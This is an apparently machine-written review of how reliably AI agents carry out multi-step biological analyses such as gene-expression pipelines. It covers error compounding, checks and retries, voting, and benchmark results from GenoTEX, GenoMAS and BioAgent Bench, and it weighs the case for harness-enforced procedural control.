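# Reliability of AI agents on multi-step biological analyses, and the case for procedural control

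## Biological analysis pipelines, AI agents and procedural control

A biological analysis pipeline is a chain of computing steps that turns raw data, such as measurements of gene activity in tissue samples, into a result that a biologist can interpret. Each step uses the output of earlier ones. Researchers have recently begun to hand such pipelines to AI agents, which are language-model-based systems that can write and run code. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 115 studies of biological and medical agents from January 2023 to September 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*.

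Researchers disagree about how much freedom AI agents should have in biological analyses. Some argue for procedural control, meaning rules that the model cannot change, which set the agent's steps, their order, and what must be true before the next step begins. Others argue that a capable agent can plan and carry out the work itself. The disagreement matters because an early mistake in a pipeline can invalidate every later result even if the program runs to the end.

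### From public data to a list of genes

One common analysis looks for genes whose activity differs between people with and without a disease. In *GenoTEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote a standard procedure for this analysis. Nine trained bioinformaticians then applied it over 20 weeks to 1,384 questions about 132 diseases and other traits.

The analyst first chooses a dataset from a public archive, such as the Gene Expression Omnibus. Each dataset comes from one study of a group of patients. The analyst should check its description to confirm that the study measured gene expression, rather than another signal such as DNA methylation, and that it recorded the disease in question. Of the 911 candidate datasets in GenoTEX, the experts found 467 relevant and successfully prepared 448. If several datasets qualify, the analyst uses the one with the most samples. Data on the wrong condition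 will go through every later step without causing an error, and the final gene list will describe that condition instead of the intended one.

Next the analyst works out which patients had the disease. Archives hold this information as free text, in whatever form the original study used. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the trait is breast cancer but no field has that name. The samples come from breast and lung cancers, and the useful column is "histology". Some entries name breast cancer subtypes, such as "TNBC" (triple-negative breast cancer), and others read "adenocarcinoma". An analyst who knows these terms codes the subtypes as 1 and adenocarcinoma as 0, because in this study "adenocarcinoma" refers to the lung cancers. Elsewhere it could describe a breast tumour, so the same rule can't be applied to every study.

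The damage from a wrong label can be large. Liu, Li and Wang (2025), in *GenoMAS*, describe a study of portal hypertension, high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver. The study has 14 samples from healthy livers, 18 from patients with an unexplained form of the disease, and 22 from patients with cirrhosis, the most common cause. GenoTEX's definition gives 40 cases and 14 controls. Three of the agents the team tested coded cirrhosis as a control in at least one attempt, which gives 18 cases and 36 controls. A regression on those labels still returns genes, but they separate the unexplained form from a mixture of healthy livers and cirrhosis.

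The expression data also need translating. Many datasets come from microarrays, chips that carry short DNA probes, and the raw table identifies each probe by a number such as 7892501, where a biologist needs a gene name such as TP53. The analyst looks up the numbers in an annotation table, averages the probes that measure the same gene, and replaces outdated gene names with current ones. Regression software will accept a table that still has probe numbers, and the analyst could translate the resulting list afterwards. But an analysis can't join two datasets by gene name if one of them still has only probe numbers.

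The analyst then matches expression values to patient labels, drops samples that have no label or lack more than 20% of their gene values, and fills the remaining gaps with averages. Next, the analyst normalises each gene by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all genes are on one scale. Without this step, a gene with numerically large values needs only a small coefficient to affect the prediction, so a regression that penalises large coefficients will favour it for no biological reason.

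Batch effects are differences between samples caused by laboratory processing rather than by differences between the people sampled. Suppose a laboratory processed most of the patients' samples in spring and most of the healthy volunteers' samples in autumn, with new reagents. Many genes could then appear to differ between the groups because of the reagents. In the GenoTEX procedure, the analyst checks for gaps in the eigenvalues of the data, which are a sign that the samples fall into distinct groups. If there are gaps, the analyst uses a linear mixed model, which accounts for similarity among samples separately from the effect of each gene. An analyst who skips this correction may report genes that appear to differ between the groups because of when the samples were processed.

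The last step is the regression. An average GenoTEX dataset has 167 samples and about 18,500 genes, far too few samples for ordinary regression to settle on one answer. Where there are no batch effects, the analyst uses the Lasso, which chooses the coefficients b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼbⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the label of patient i, xᵢⱼ is the normalised expression of gene j in that patient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the genes with non-zero coefficients are the answer. The analyst picks λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on four fifths of the samples and testing it on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. The mixed model instead gives each gene a p-value, which the analyst has to correct for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 925 of 18,500 genes would pass a threshold of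 0.05 even if none were linked to the disease. Most GenoTEX questions also involve a second factor, such as age, sex or another illness. If the patients are older than the controls and the analyst leaves age out, the list may contain genes whose expression changes with age.

Any of these wrong choices can cause a silent error, in which the run finishes with a wrong result and no error message. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) reports a case from ClawBio, a library of analysis modules for agents. A module that recommends drug doses from genetic data received an empty file and returned "all-normal" results with doses for 51 drugs. When Corpas and colleagues repeated the test on a later release, the module stopped with an explicit error. They point out that conventional bioinformatics software also fails silently, though people can now write and share new modules faster than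 anyone can audit them.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own produces text. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by observing information, choosing actions, using tools, receiving feedback and updating its next steps. In many such systems, the model writes a structured request, for example to run a piece of code. Separate software, called the harness, executes the request and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The harness also supplies the tools and memory, keeps the logs and sets the permissions. An agent is the model and the harness together, so changing either can affect how well the agent works.

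Authors define "agent" differently. Qi and colleagues exclude systems that answer in a single turn or follow a set sequence of prompts without making decisions. Corpas and colleagues propose disturbing an intermediate result to test whether the system changes its plan. They also require an agent to work within a library of validated operations, which makes some control part of the definition. Ahn's wider definition leaves the amount of control open, so it is more useful for comparing agents that have much freedom with agents that have little.

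### The range of control

A fixed script runs the same commands in the same order every time, leaving no decisions to make during the run. This works well when the data always arrive in the same form, but public expression data vary in form between studies. The GenoTEX analysts wrote an average of 261 lines of code per dataset, and a rule for one study's histology column is of little use in the next.

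Workflow engines such as Snakemake, Nextflow and Galaxy manage larger pipelines. A developer specifies the steps and how they connect. The result is a dependency graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), which shows which steps need the output of others and contains no loops. The engine runs each step once the outputs it needs are available.

Such systems are older than language models. An (2026) writes in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* that their builders wanted to make computational research more reproducible by encoding multi-step pipelines, recording where each result came from, and allowing others to rerun the whole analysis. The systems also met a practical need in genomics, where a typical pipeline chains together dozens of tools, each with its own settings, dependencies and version history. Corpas and colleagues describe managing these tools by hand as unsustainable.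 But the systems are rigid, since the developer fixes the graph in advance and the engine does not choose another tool when an intermediate result looks odd. They also do not guarantee a correct analysis, because every run will repeat a developer's mistake, such as coding cirrhosis as healthy.

An agent can also work under a written procedure that software enforces. The model still makes judgements, but this software, called the harness, limits what it can do next, with varying strictness. CellAtria, AstraZeneca's agent for single-cell data, calls the tools of a standardised pipeline instead of writing new code for each analysis. GenoMAS is less strict. Its models choose each step from a prepared list, can skip steps or go back, and write their own code, which a language model then reviews. The harness guarantees that the code is reviewed, but the verdict does not come from a deterministic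 tool, meaning a program that always returns the same output for the same input and settings.

An even looser form of control gives the agent the same procedure only as text in its instructions, and nothing in the harness prevents it from skipping a step. Liu and colleagues tested general agents this way on GenoMAS's task. They gave the agents the full guidelines and step descriptions, and reminded them that they could carry out all or some of the steps, in any order they chose.

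The same team also tried giving the agents only the goal. The shorter instructions specified a table with one row per sample and columns for the trait, age, sex and the expression of each gene under its gene symbol, but left the method to the agents. In both conditions the agents were unconstrained, meaning they chose their own steps, order and checks, even when they had a procedure to read.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

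Calling an agent reliable can mean that it finishes the analysis, that its result is correct, or that it gives the same result on a second run. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the other two.

Completion is the easiest to measure. The completion rate is the share of required steps or outputs that an agent produces, whether or not their content is right. The "success rate" in the GenoMAS paper is one such measure. A problem counts as a success if the code runs without errors and saves its results in the right place, regardless of which genes the agent identifies.

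To measure correctness, evaluators need a reference answer. For gene lists they often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of listed genes that are right) with recall (the share of right genes that the list includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has 100 genes and an agent lists 50, of which 40 are in the reference. Precision is 80%, recall is 40%, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 53.3%. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. An agent that listed all 18,500 genes would have perfect recall but an F1 of about 1%.

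An AI agent can complete an analysis and still get results wrong. Liu and colleagues gave GenoMAS data that experts had already prepared and ran the statistical step with and without batch correction. The success rate was 100% both times, but F1 was 95.26% with the correction and 69.64% without it.

No one knows the full set of genes behind most diseases, so GenoTEX uses expert analyses as its reference standard. Two bioinformaticians analysed each trait independently, and an experienced researcher chose the better version and refined it. Scored against the final version, the bioinformaticians averaged an F1 of 70.51%. That figure is probably too high, because the final version was a refinement of one of the two analyses being scored. GenoTEX attributes the disagreement largely to the coding of patient data, where several approaches can be reasonable. A score well below 100% may therefore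 reflect defensible choices as well as mistakes.

Repeatability can be measured without a reference answer by checking run-to-run agreement, which is how similar the results are when the same agent repeats the same task. One measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If one run lists 80 genes, another lists 70, and 50 appear in both, the two lists contain 100 different genes and the overlap is 50%. F1 for the same lists would be 66.7%, so Jaccard and F1 figures are not directly comparable. Jaccard overlap can also measure agreement with a reference, and GenoTEX uses it to compare the samples and columns in an agent's prepared table with those in the experts' table.

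Results can agree closely and still be wrong, as the workflow engine with the wrong cirrhosis label shows. One correct answer also does not guarantee another, because the bioinformatics code a general language model writes varies from one session to the next, as Corpas and colleagues note.

### The two positions

In the GenoMAS paper, Liu and colleagues tested six existing agents on gene expression data and concluded that all of them had "insufficient mechanisms for precise procedural control". They argue that general instructions are not enough because agents make consequential early errors that spread through the later steps. Detailed instructions are not enough either, because the agents have no mechanism that keeps them to the procedure or lets them recover once the workflow as a whole has gone wrong. Liu and colleagues want enforced structure with some freedom to handle exceptions, since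 they consider fixed workflows too rigid for unusual cases.

*Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a general biomedical agent from Stanford University and its partners. The paper argues that agents built around narrow, specialised workflows cannot move between the many kinds of task that biomedical research involves. The Biomni agent composes its own workflows, "entirely without relying on predefined templates or rigid task flows". It selects tools and databases that suit the request, drafts a plan, carries out each step as code, and revises the plan as results come in. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports the team's view that the agent makes science more rigorous and more reproducible because it provides citations and tracks its work. Such a record can help others check or repeat what the agent did in one run, but it does not show whether the agent would choose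 the same steps in a new run.

GenoMAS is designed for a well-specified analysis that recurs over more than a thousand questions, so experts can write the procedure once. Huang and colleagues instead designed Biomni to cover 25 fields of biology without a hardcoded workflow for each task. Human experts verified Biomni's specialised tools with test cases before the agent could use them, but the model chooses the steps and their order. The GenoMAS team wants software to limit those choices.

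## How errors accumulate across dependent steps, and what checking changes

The case for procedural control starts from the way errors compound over many steps. Suppose a pipeline has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error spoils the result. The whole run is then correct with probability pⁿ. For 16 steps, this is 0.85 if p is 0.99 and 0.44 if p is 0.95, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right would still get more than half of its 16-step runs wrong.

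The same formula supports an argument for freer agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that the chance of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 14 steps at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a better model might manage a 16-step analysis without outside control.

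### Checks and retries

Now put a check after every step. It catches a fraction d of wrong outputs and, for the moment, never rejects a right one. An output passes if it is right, with probability p, or if it is wrong and the check misses it, with probability (1−p)(1−d). The chance that a finished run is right becomes

[p / (p + (1−p)(1−d))]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.95 and a check catches a fraction d = 0.8 of its errors, 96% of outputs pass, and 95 of every 96 that pass are right. When all 16 steps of an analysis pass, the chance that all of them are right is 0.85, about the same as for an unchecked agent that makes a fifth as many errors.

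If the harness stops when a check fails, only 52% of runs finish. The share of all runs that finish with a right answer stays at 44%, the same as without the check, but a finished run is more trustworthy because most of the wrong runs now stop instead of returning a result. If the agent may retry each rejected step once, and the new attempt is independent of the old one, 97% of runs finish and 82% of all runs finish with a right answer. The retry lets more runs finish, but about 85% of finished runs are right with or without it.

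The placement of the check also matters. If a perfect check examined only the final result and the agent could repeat the whole run once, it would end with a right answer 69% of the time, after an average of 25 steps. The imperfect check at each step does better with about 17 steps, because a rejection means repeating only one step instead of the whole run. A perfect final check is also unrealistic in biology, since nobody has the right gene list for a new question.

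Real checks sometimes reject good output. If f is the share of right outputs that a check rejects, an attempt passes with probability

a = p(1−f) + (1−p)(1−d)

A finished run is then correct with probability [p(1−f)/a]ⁿ. A run finishes with probability aⁿ if there are no retries, and [1−(1−a)²]ⁿ if each step can be retried once. The table applies these formulas to 16 steps with p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, except that the last row does not assume retries are independent.

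| Arrangement | Runs that finish | Finished runs that are right | All runs that finish and are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Check, no retry | 52% | 85% | 44% |
| Check, one independent retry | 97% | 85% | 82% |
| Check that also rejects 10% of good outputs, one independent retry | 75% | 83% | 62% |
| Check, one retry, half of the caught mistakes recur | 72% | 85% | 61% |

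False rejections mostly reduce the number of completed runs and hardly change trust in the runs that finish. But if a check rejects good and bad output at the same rate (f = d), the formula for trust returns to pⁿ. Knowing that a check catches 80% of errors is therefore of little use without also knowing how much good work it rejects.

Agents make false rejections too. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four instances in which an agent mistook total processor time for elapsed time, believed a training script had run 13 to 42 times longer than it had, and stopped it. When a deterministic check wrongly rejects valid work, retrying may not help. For example, a rule that every dataset must include both sexes would reject every sound study of prostate cancer, however often the agent tried again.

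### Whether the failure rate is constant

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a task. The best-known evidence on this comes from software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compared AI agents' success on tasks with the time people needed for them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits those results about as well as METR's own curve. On this model each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

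In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

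The difference matters most where reliability has to be high. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task could complete tasks of about nine minutes with 99% reliability if k were 1, but only tasks of about half a minute if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a task length at 99% reliability about 20 times longer, so Ord regards such estimates as deeply uncertain.

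These curves also can't show how the failure rate changes within a single task. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and averaging over them can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord raised this in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same success-by-length curve can be compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within tasks.

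Zhao then tested the same steps in shorter and longer tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, had to calculate a chain of numbers, each dependent on the one before. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So p depends on the surrounding task as well as on the model and the step. A harness that gives the model only what the current step needs might therefore raise p before any checking.

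Despite these complications, pⁿ is often a fair approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) drew on 10,664 runs and found that a constant proportional decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The others had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. Cliffs make pipelines harder to plan because they can't be predicted from good results on short analyses.

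### How one error leads to another

An early mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

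To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect when the record was clean but still became less accurate when it contained errors.

By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This weakens the case for control where an agent runs on such a model. But a turn counted as accurate if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model could be accurate at turn 100 and still report a wrong sum. Similarly, an agent can correctly run a regression on patients it has mislabelled.

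In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied agents that build on their own faulty work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 programming requests. Each request went to the agent in a fresh conversation, so only the code carried over. Hidden tests graded the agent's work on every request, and the agent never saw the results.

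The ten models completed an average of 95% of single requests but only 51% of chains. At p = 0.95, the formula predicts that 36% of chains will contain no error, which is close to the 39% observed. In another 12% of chains, an agent made an error but had repaired it by the end, so the formula somewhat underestimates how many chains are completed.

Such repairs were uncommon, with agents eventually fixing only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. They were also about twice as likely to fail a request when the code it built on was already broken. Early errors may do even more damage in biological pipelines, because every gene in the final list depends on the patient labels, whereas a new feature in a program may not use the broken code.

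### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Other studies also find that agents recover from some errors. *MASIF* (2026) examined hidden intermediate failures in multi-agent systems. The agent corrected its own error in 20.3% of these failures and worked around it in 14.3%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures are not a general rate of recovery, because the sample excludes every run that an agent rescued and a language model annotated the runs. They do suggest that an independent check could often use evidence the agent has already collected.

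The easiest check is to ask a model to review the work. Cuadron and Gupta had models judge whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. Their verdicts barely depended on whether the code was correct, so f is close to d and the check adds almost nothing.

It helped more to tell the agent after each failed request that an external check had failed and give it one chance to repair the code, which raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. The repairs also broke some working tests, and the share of chains where this happened rose by 3 to 9 points. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their misses when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed.

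### When a retry repeats the mistake

An eight-point gain is far smaller than the jump from 44% to 82% in the worked example, partly because a second attempt by the same model is not independent of the first. The last row of the table shows the case where half of the caught mistakes recur and the check catches them again. Only 72% of runs then finish, instead of 97%, but those that finish are as trustworthy as before. They would be less trustworthy if the model replaced a mistake that the check catches with one that it misses.

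The evidence suggests that attempts are strongly dependent, with agents failing repeatedly on certain requests. If every attempt at a chain in Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark had an independent 51% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 71%. For 16% of the chains, all ten models failed on the first attempt. If their failures were independent, we would expect this for fewer than one chain in the whole benchmark.

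Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that retries help less than they would if attempts were independent, because the failed attempt usually stays in the text the model reads when it tries again. In a software vendor's results, an agent solved 76.1% of programming problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, while independence predicts 98.6%. But Yang also cites an agent that started afresh each time and still improved only from 33.2% to 49.5% in five attempts, while independence predicts 87%. Removing the failed attempt may help, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

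A different model may miss the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This tendency was stronger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If two models both mistake cirrhosis for a control condition, neither will catch that error when reviewing the other's labels.

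An agent that goes back to an earlier state and retries can also repeat its mistake if it follows the same faulty plan or policy. This would have happened in 56 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined.

Retrying a step carries a further risk if the attempt that seemed to fail had already taken effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. For example, a script might log-transform an expression table, overwrite the file and then time out. An agent that reruns it will log-transform the data twice. The paper's remedy is to check whether the intended result already exists before trying again.

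### Checks of format and checks of meaning

The catch rate d depends on the kind of mistake. A format check tests whether a file exists, has the required columns and contains numbers where it should, while a check of meaning tests whether those numbers describe the right thing. In the portal hypertension study, a table that codes cirrhosis as a control still has a 0 or a 1 for every patient, so it passes any format check. Catching the error requires comparing the number of cases in the table with the number that the study's description implies.

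Suppose half of an agent's mistakes are in meaning and half are in format, and a check catches all the format mistakes but none of the others. Then d is 0.5, and a finished 16-step run is right 66% of the time, which better format checks can't improve.

Deterministic tools can make some checks of meaning, such as comparing each patient's recorded sex with the activity of genes on the Y chromosome, which exposes many swapped samples. But a person or a model, rather than the harness, has to judge whether "adenocarcinoma" marks a control in a particular study. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models acting as judges tend to overlook factual errors that are small or buried in long text, and that they had more trouble locating the first error in long runs. These findings favour checking a judgement when the agent makes it over reviewing the whole log afterwards.

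Some errors also do more damage than others, though the formula treats them all as fatal. Without batch correction, GenoMAS's gene lists got worse but kept some value, whereas a wrong definition of the disease can make a list useless. If only 6 of 16 steps can spoil a result, an unchecked run with p = 0.95 is right 74% of the time. With checks on those six steps at d = 0.8, a finished run is right 94% of the time. A few good checks of meaning may therefore prevent more wrong results than a format check at every step.

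### Small steps and voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used controlled steps to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning.

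Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The harness sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other. If errors are independent and the right answer competes with one wrong answer, s steps all come out right with probability

[1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The team required a lead of three votes (k = 3). In the 16-step example with p = 0.95, that lead would raise the chance of a correct result from 44% to 99.8%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why a million steps were practical.

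The harness also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. These format checks helped with content errors too, because a model whose reasoning had gone wrong often broke the format as well. As a result, there were fewer steps where both of the first two votes were wrong.

Voting worked because the errors were nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Even so, one step of the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally on their running totals, so its success on the puzzle does not extend to all simple tasks.

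Voting is less suited to biological analysis than to the Towers of Hanoi. Every Hanoi position has one correct next move under the given strategy, and the prompt contains everything needed to find it. In a gene expression study, the right label may depend on medical knowledge or on a remark in the original paper, and experts can defend more than one label. If a model reads a column correctly only 40% of the time, sampling until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. *DIANOIA* (2026) describes this failure and another that affects code, where correct programs can differ from one another and split the vote. Taking five samples and voting gained only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems.

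The parts of a biological pipeline that most resemble the puzzle, such as translating probe numbers into gene names, can be done by a deterministic tool instead of a language model. The model's remaining work is mostly judgement, where voting is least dependable.

Dividing work among agents can also lose information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) used records of AI research agents to estimate how much survives when one agent summarises its findings for another. Each added layer of agents lost about 45% of the findings. The estimate counts a search result as kept only if the agent's next turn names it, so it may overstate the loss, and it comes from open-ended research rather than fixed pipelines. Such loss is still a risk when agents share a biological analysis. For example, the agent that labels the patients may read that the laboratory processed its samples in two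 batches but leave this out of its summary, so the agent responsible for batch correction would not know.

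## Tests on routine analyses: completion, repeatability and damaged inputs

How much an agent gains from outside control depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often it notices them. Three benchmarks from the first half of 2026 tested this by giving unconstrained agents well-specified biological tasks. The best agent on BioAgent Bench completed every step, while the best agents on CompBioBench and scBench answered 83% and 53% of questions correctly. Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks' different criteria for success.

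### Ten complete pipelines

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) contains ten common analyses that run from supplied data to a finished table. In one, the agent looks for the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family. In another, it identifies the viruses in a sick dolphin's faeces. Each prompt gave the goal and the columns of the final table but mostly left the method to the agent. The team supplied reference data, such as genomes, where needed. It chose only analyses that take less than four hours and 48 GB of memory, which favoured small organisms and tidy inputs.

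The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, which are general-purpose coding harnesses. They could install software and use the internet. They were instructed to save the output of each step in its own folder, but no software enforced a procedure.

In these results, first released in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps in Codex CLI. Gemini 3 Pro completed 97%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 92.5%. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. Changing the harness could affect completion more than changing the model. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 68% in OpenCode, while Qwen3-Coder rose from 0% in Codex CLI to 63% in OpenCode. Opus 4.5 stayed above 90% in all three harnesses.

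Fa and colleagues conclude that leading agents can complete multi-step pipelines without elaborate custom software around them. The scores support this conclusion only for finishing routine analyses, and each score is based on one run per task.

### What the completion rate counts

A language model, GPT-5.1, graded the runs using the agent's final table, the expected table, and a list of the folders and files the agent had created. It estimated how many steps the task required and how many the agent had completed. Its instructions were to "prioritize evaluation of the pipeline completion over the correctness of the results".

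The team made this choice because a fixed checklist would penalise valid work. For example, several programs can find genetic variants in the same data, but they need different numbers of steps. The team classifies only four of the ten tasks as having an outcome that a grader can mark simply as right or wrong.

An agent can score 100% with a wrong answer because the grader received the names of intermediate files but not their contents. An alignment to the wrong genome can have the same file name as an alignment to the right one. Fa and colleagues acknowledge that such a grader can reward runs that merely look plausible, and that theirs was inconsistent about how many steps it accepted.

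The grader also recorded whether the final results matched the expected ones, but the completion rate does not include this. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, June 2026) reported both measures for four agents built on the same family of models. The simplest agent, which alternated between reasoning and acting, completed 86% of the steps and reached a final result on nine of the ten tasks, but matched the expected answer on only two. A multi-agent system also finished nine tasks and matched the expected answer on five.

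An agent using Biomni's harness finished all ten tasks and got eight right. So did an agent that Yang and colleagues gave a library of procedures learned from earlier runs. All four agents finished nearly the same number of tasks, but the number they got right ranged from two to eight. The harness clearly affected correctness, but this is not evidence for procedural control in particular, because Biomni plans its own steps and did as well as the agent with stored procedures.

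### Repeating the same task

Fa and colleagues repeated the tasks with GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI to measure how well the runs agreed. Their conference slides list four runs for most tasks and three for the cystic fibrosis task. One task, finding variants in a human sample, ran only once because it needed so much computing. The paper reports a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.43 and a mean correlation of 0.73 between numerical results.

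The nine published overlaps actually average 0.48. Dividing their sum by ten, as if the unrepeated task had scored zero, gives the lower figure. The overlaps vary widely, as the table of Fa and colleagues' results shows. The table also includes their tests with damaged data, irrelevant "decoy" files and padded prompts.

| Task | Jaccard overlap | Correlation | Damaged data | Decoy file | Change in completion with padded prompt (points) |
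|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript quantities | 1.000 | 1.000 | Noticed | Ignored | 0 |
| Cystic fibrosis mutation | 1.000 | – | Missed | Ignored | 0 |
| Yeast gene expression | 0.978 | 0.995 | Noticed | Ignored | −100 |
| Dolphin viruses | 0.667 | 1.000 | Noticed | Ignored | 0 |
| Bacterial communities | 0.395 | 0.746 | Noticed | Used | −100 |
| Alzheimer's mouse pathways | 0.160 | 0.219 | Missed | Ignored | −12.5 |
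| Single cells from muscle | 0.114 | 0.395 | Noticed | Ignored | −100 |
| Bacterial gene clusters | 0.004 | – | Missed | Used | −20 |
| *E. coli* mutations | 0.000 | – | Noticed | Ignored | +75 |
| Human variants | – | – | Noticed | Ignored | −20 |

Three tasks gave almost the same table every time, and they leave the agent relatively little to decide. The cystic fibrosis task has one planted mutation to find, and the yeast task centres on a standard statistical program. In the muscle task, the agent has to group the cells, name each group, and test which genes changed with exercise, and two runs can diverge at any of these steps.

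Some of the low scores probably exaggerate the biological disagreement. The muscle comparison required both the gene and the cell type's name to match, so two runs could find the same genes and still not overlap if one wrote "satellite cells" and the other "muscle stem cells". The bacterial gene clusters had to match in the wording of their descriptions. The *E. coli* comparison used the chromosome name and position of each mutation, so an overlap of zero could mean that the runs found different mutations or that they numbered the positions of the same mutations differently.

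High scores also need careful interpretation. A complete table of transcript quantities lists every transcript in the supplied reference, so the identifiers will match across runs almost automatically. The perfect correlation between the quantities is better evidence of repeatability. But the correlations include only items that appeared in every run, so they miss disagreements about which items to report.

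Fa and colleagues suspected that differences in the agent's choices caused much of the variation, and compared the logs of four runs of the transcript task. All four used the program Salmon in the same overall way. Two used basic settings, a third kept duplicate sequences when building the index, and the fourth corrected for two kinds of bias. The team considers these differences a plausible source of variation in the results, but both agreement scores for this task were 1.000, so the settings made almost no difference to the output. The case shows that an agent may change its method from run to run without being asked, but it can't explain the poor agreement on other tasks.

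The same paper predicts that agents would become more stable with fixed tool versions, templates for settings and reference datasets chosen in advance. The prediction favours procedural control, but the team did not test it or measure how well human analysts would agree on these tasks. Experts disagreed on GenoTEX, so perfect agreement would be too high a standard for some analyses.

### Damaged data, decoys and padded prompts

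The tests with damaged data show whether an agent checks its inputs when no harness forces it to. In six tasks, Fa and colleagues replaced about 90% of the bases in some or all of the sequencing reads with N, the symbol for an unknown base, and set the quality scores to zero. The agent noticed every time, and it also noticed when every entry in the single-cell data was 777.

The agent missed the damage in the other three tasks. In the Alzheimer's task, one table of results contained constant, uninformative values. In the gene cluster task, the team had inserted 1,600 extra bases at random places in the genome data. In the cystic fibrosis task, the information about the family members was scrambled and contradicted the prompt, but the agent continued and returned a wrong answer. With intact data, the agent had given the same answer on this task in all three runs.

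Fa and colleagues think a human analyst would usually spot implausible but readable data. This seems right for the constant values but less certain for extra bases scattered through whole genomes. Like a format check, the agent caught obviously unusable data and mostly missed data that looked normal but described the wrong thing.

The agent noticed the damage in seven cases but went on with the analysis in at least four of them. In the *E. coli*, human variant and bacterial community tasks, it flagged the damage, then tried to work around it with other analyses or downloaded references. In the transcript task, it continued until a program failed.

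This is a fairly strong argument for a rule in the harness. A deterministic quality check could stop a run when most bases are unknown, even if the agent would continue. That check would not catch the scrambled family, because the harness would need to compare the sample information with the prompt.

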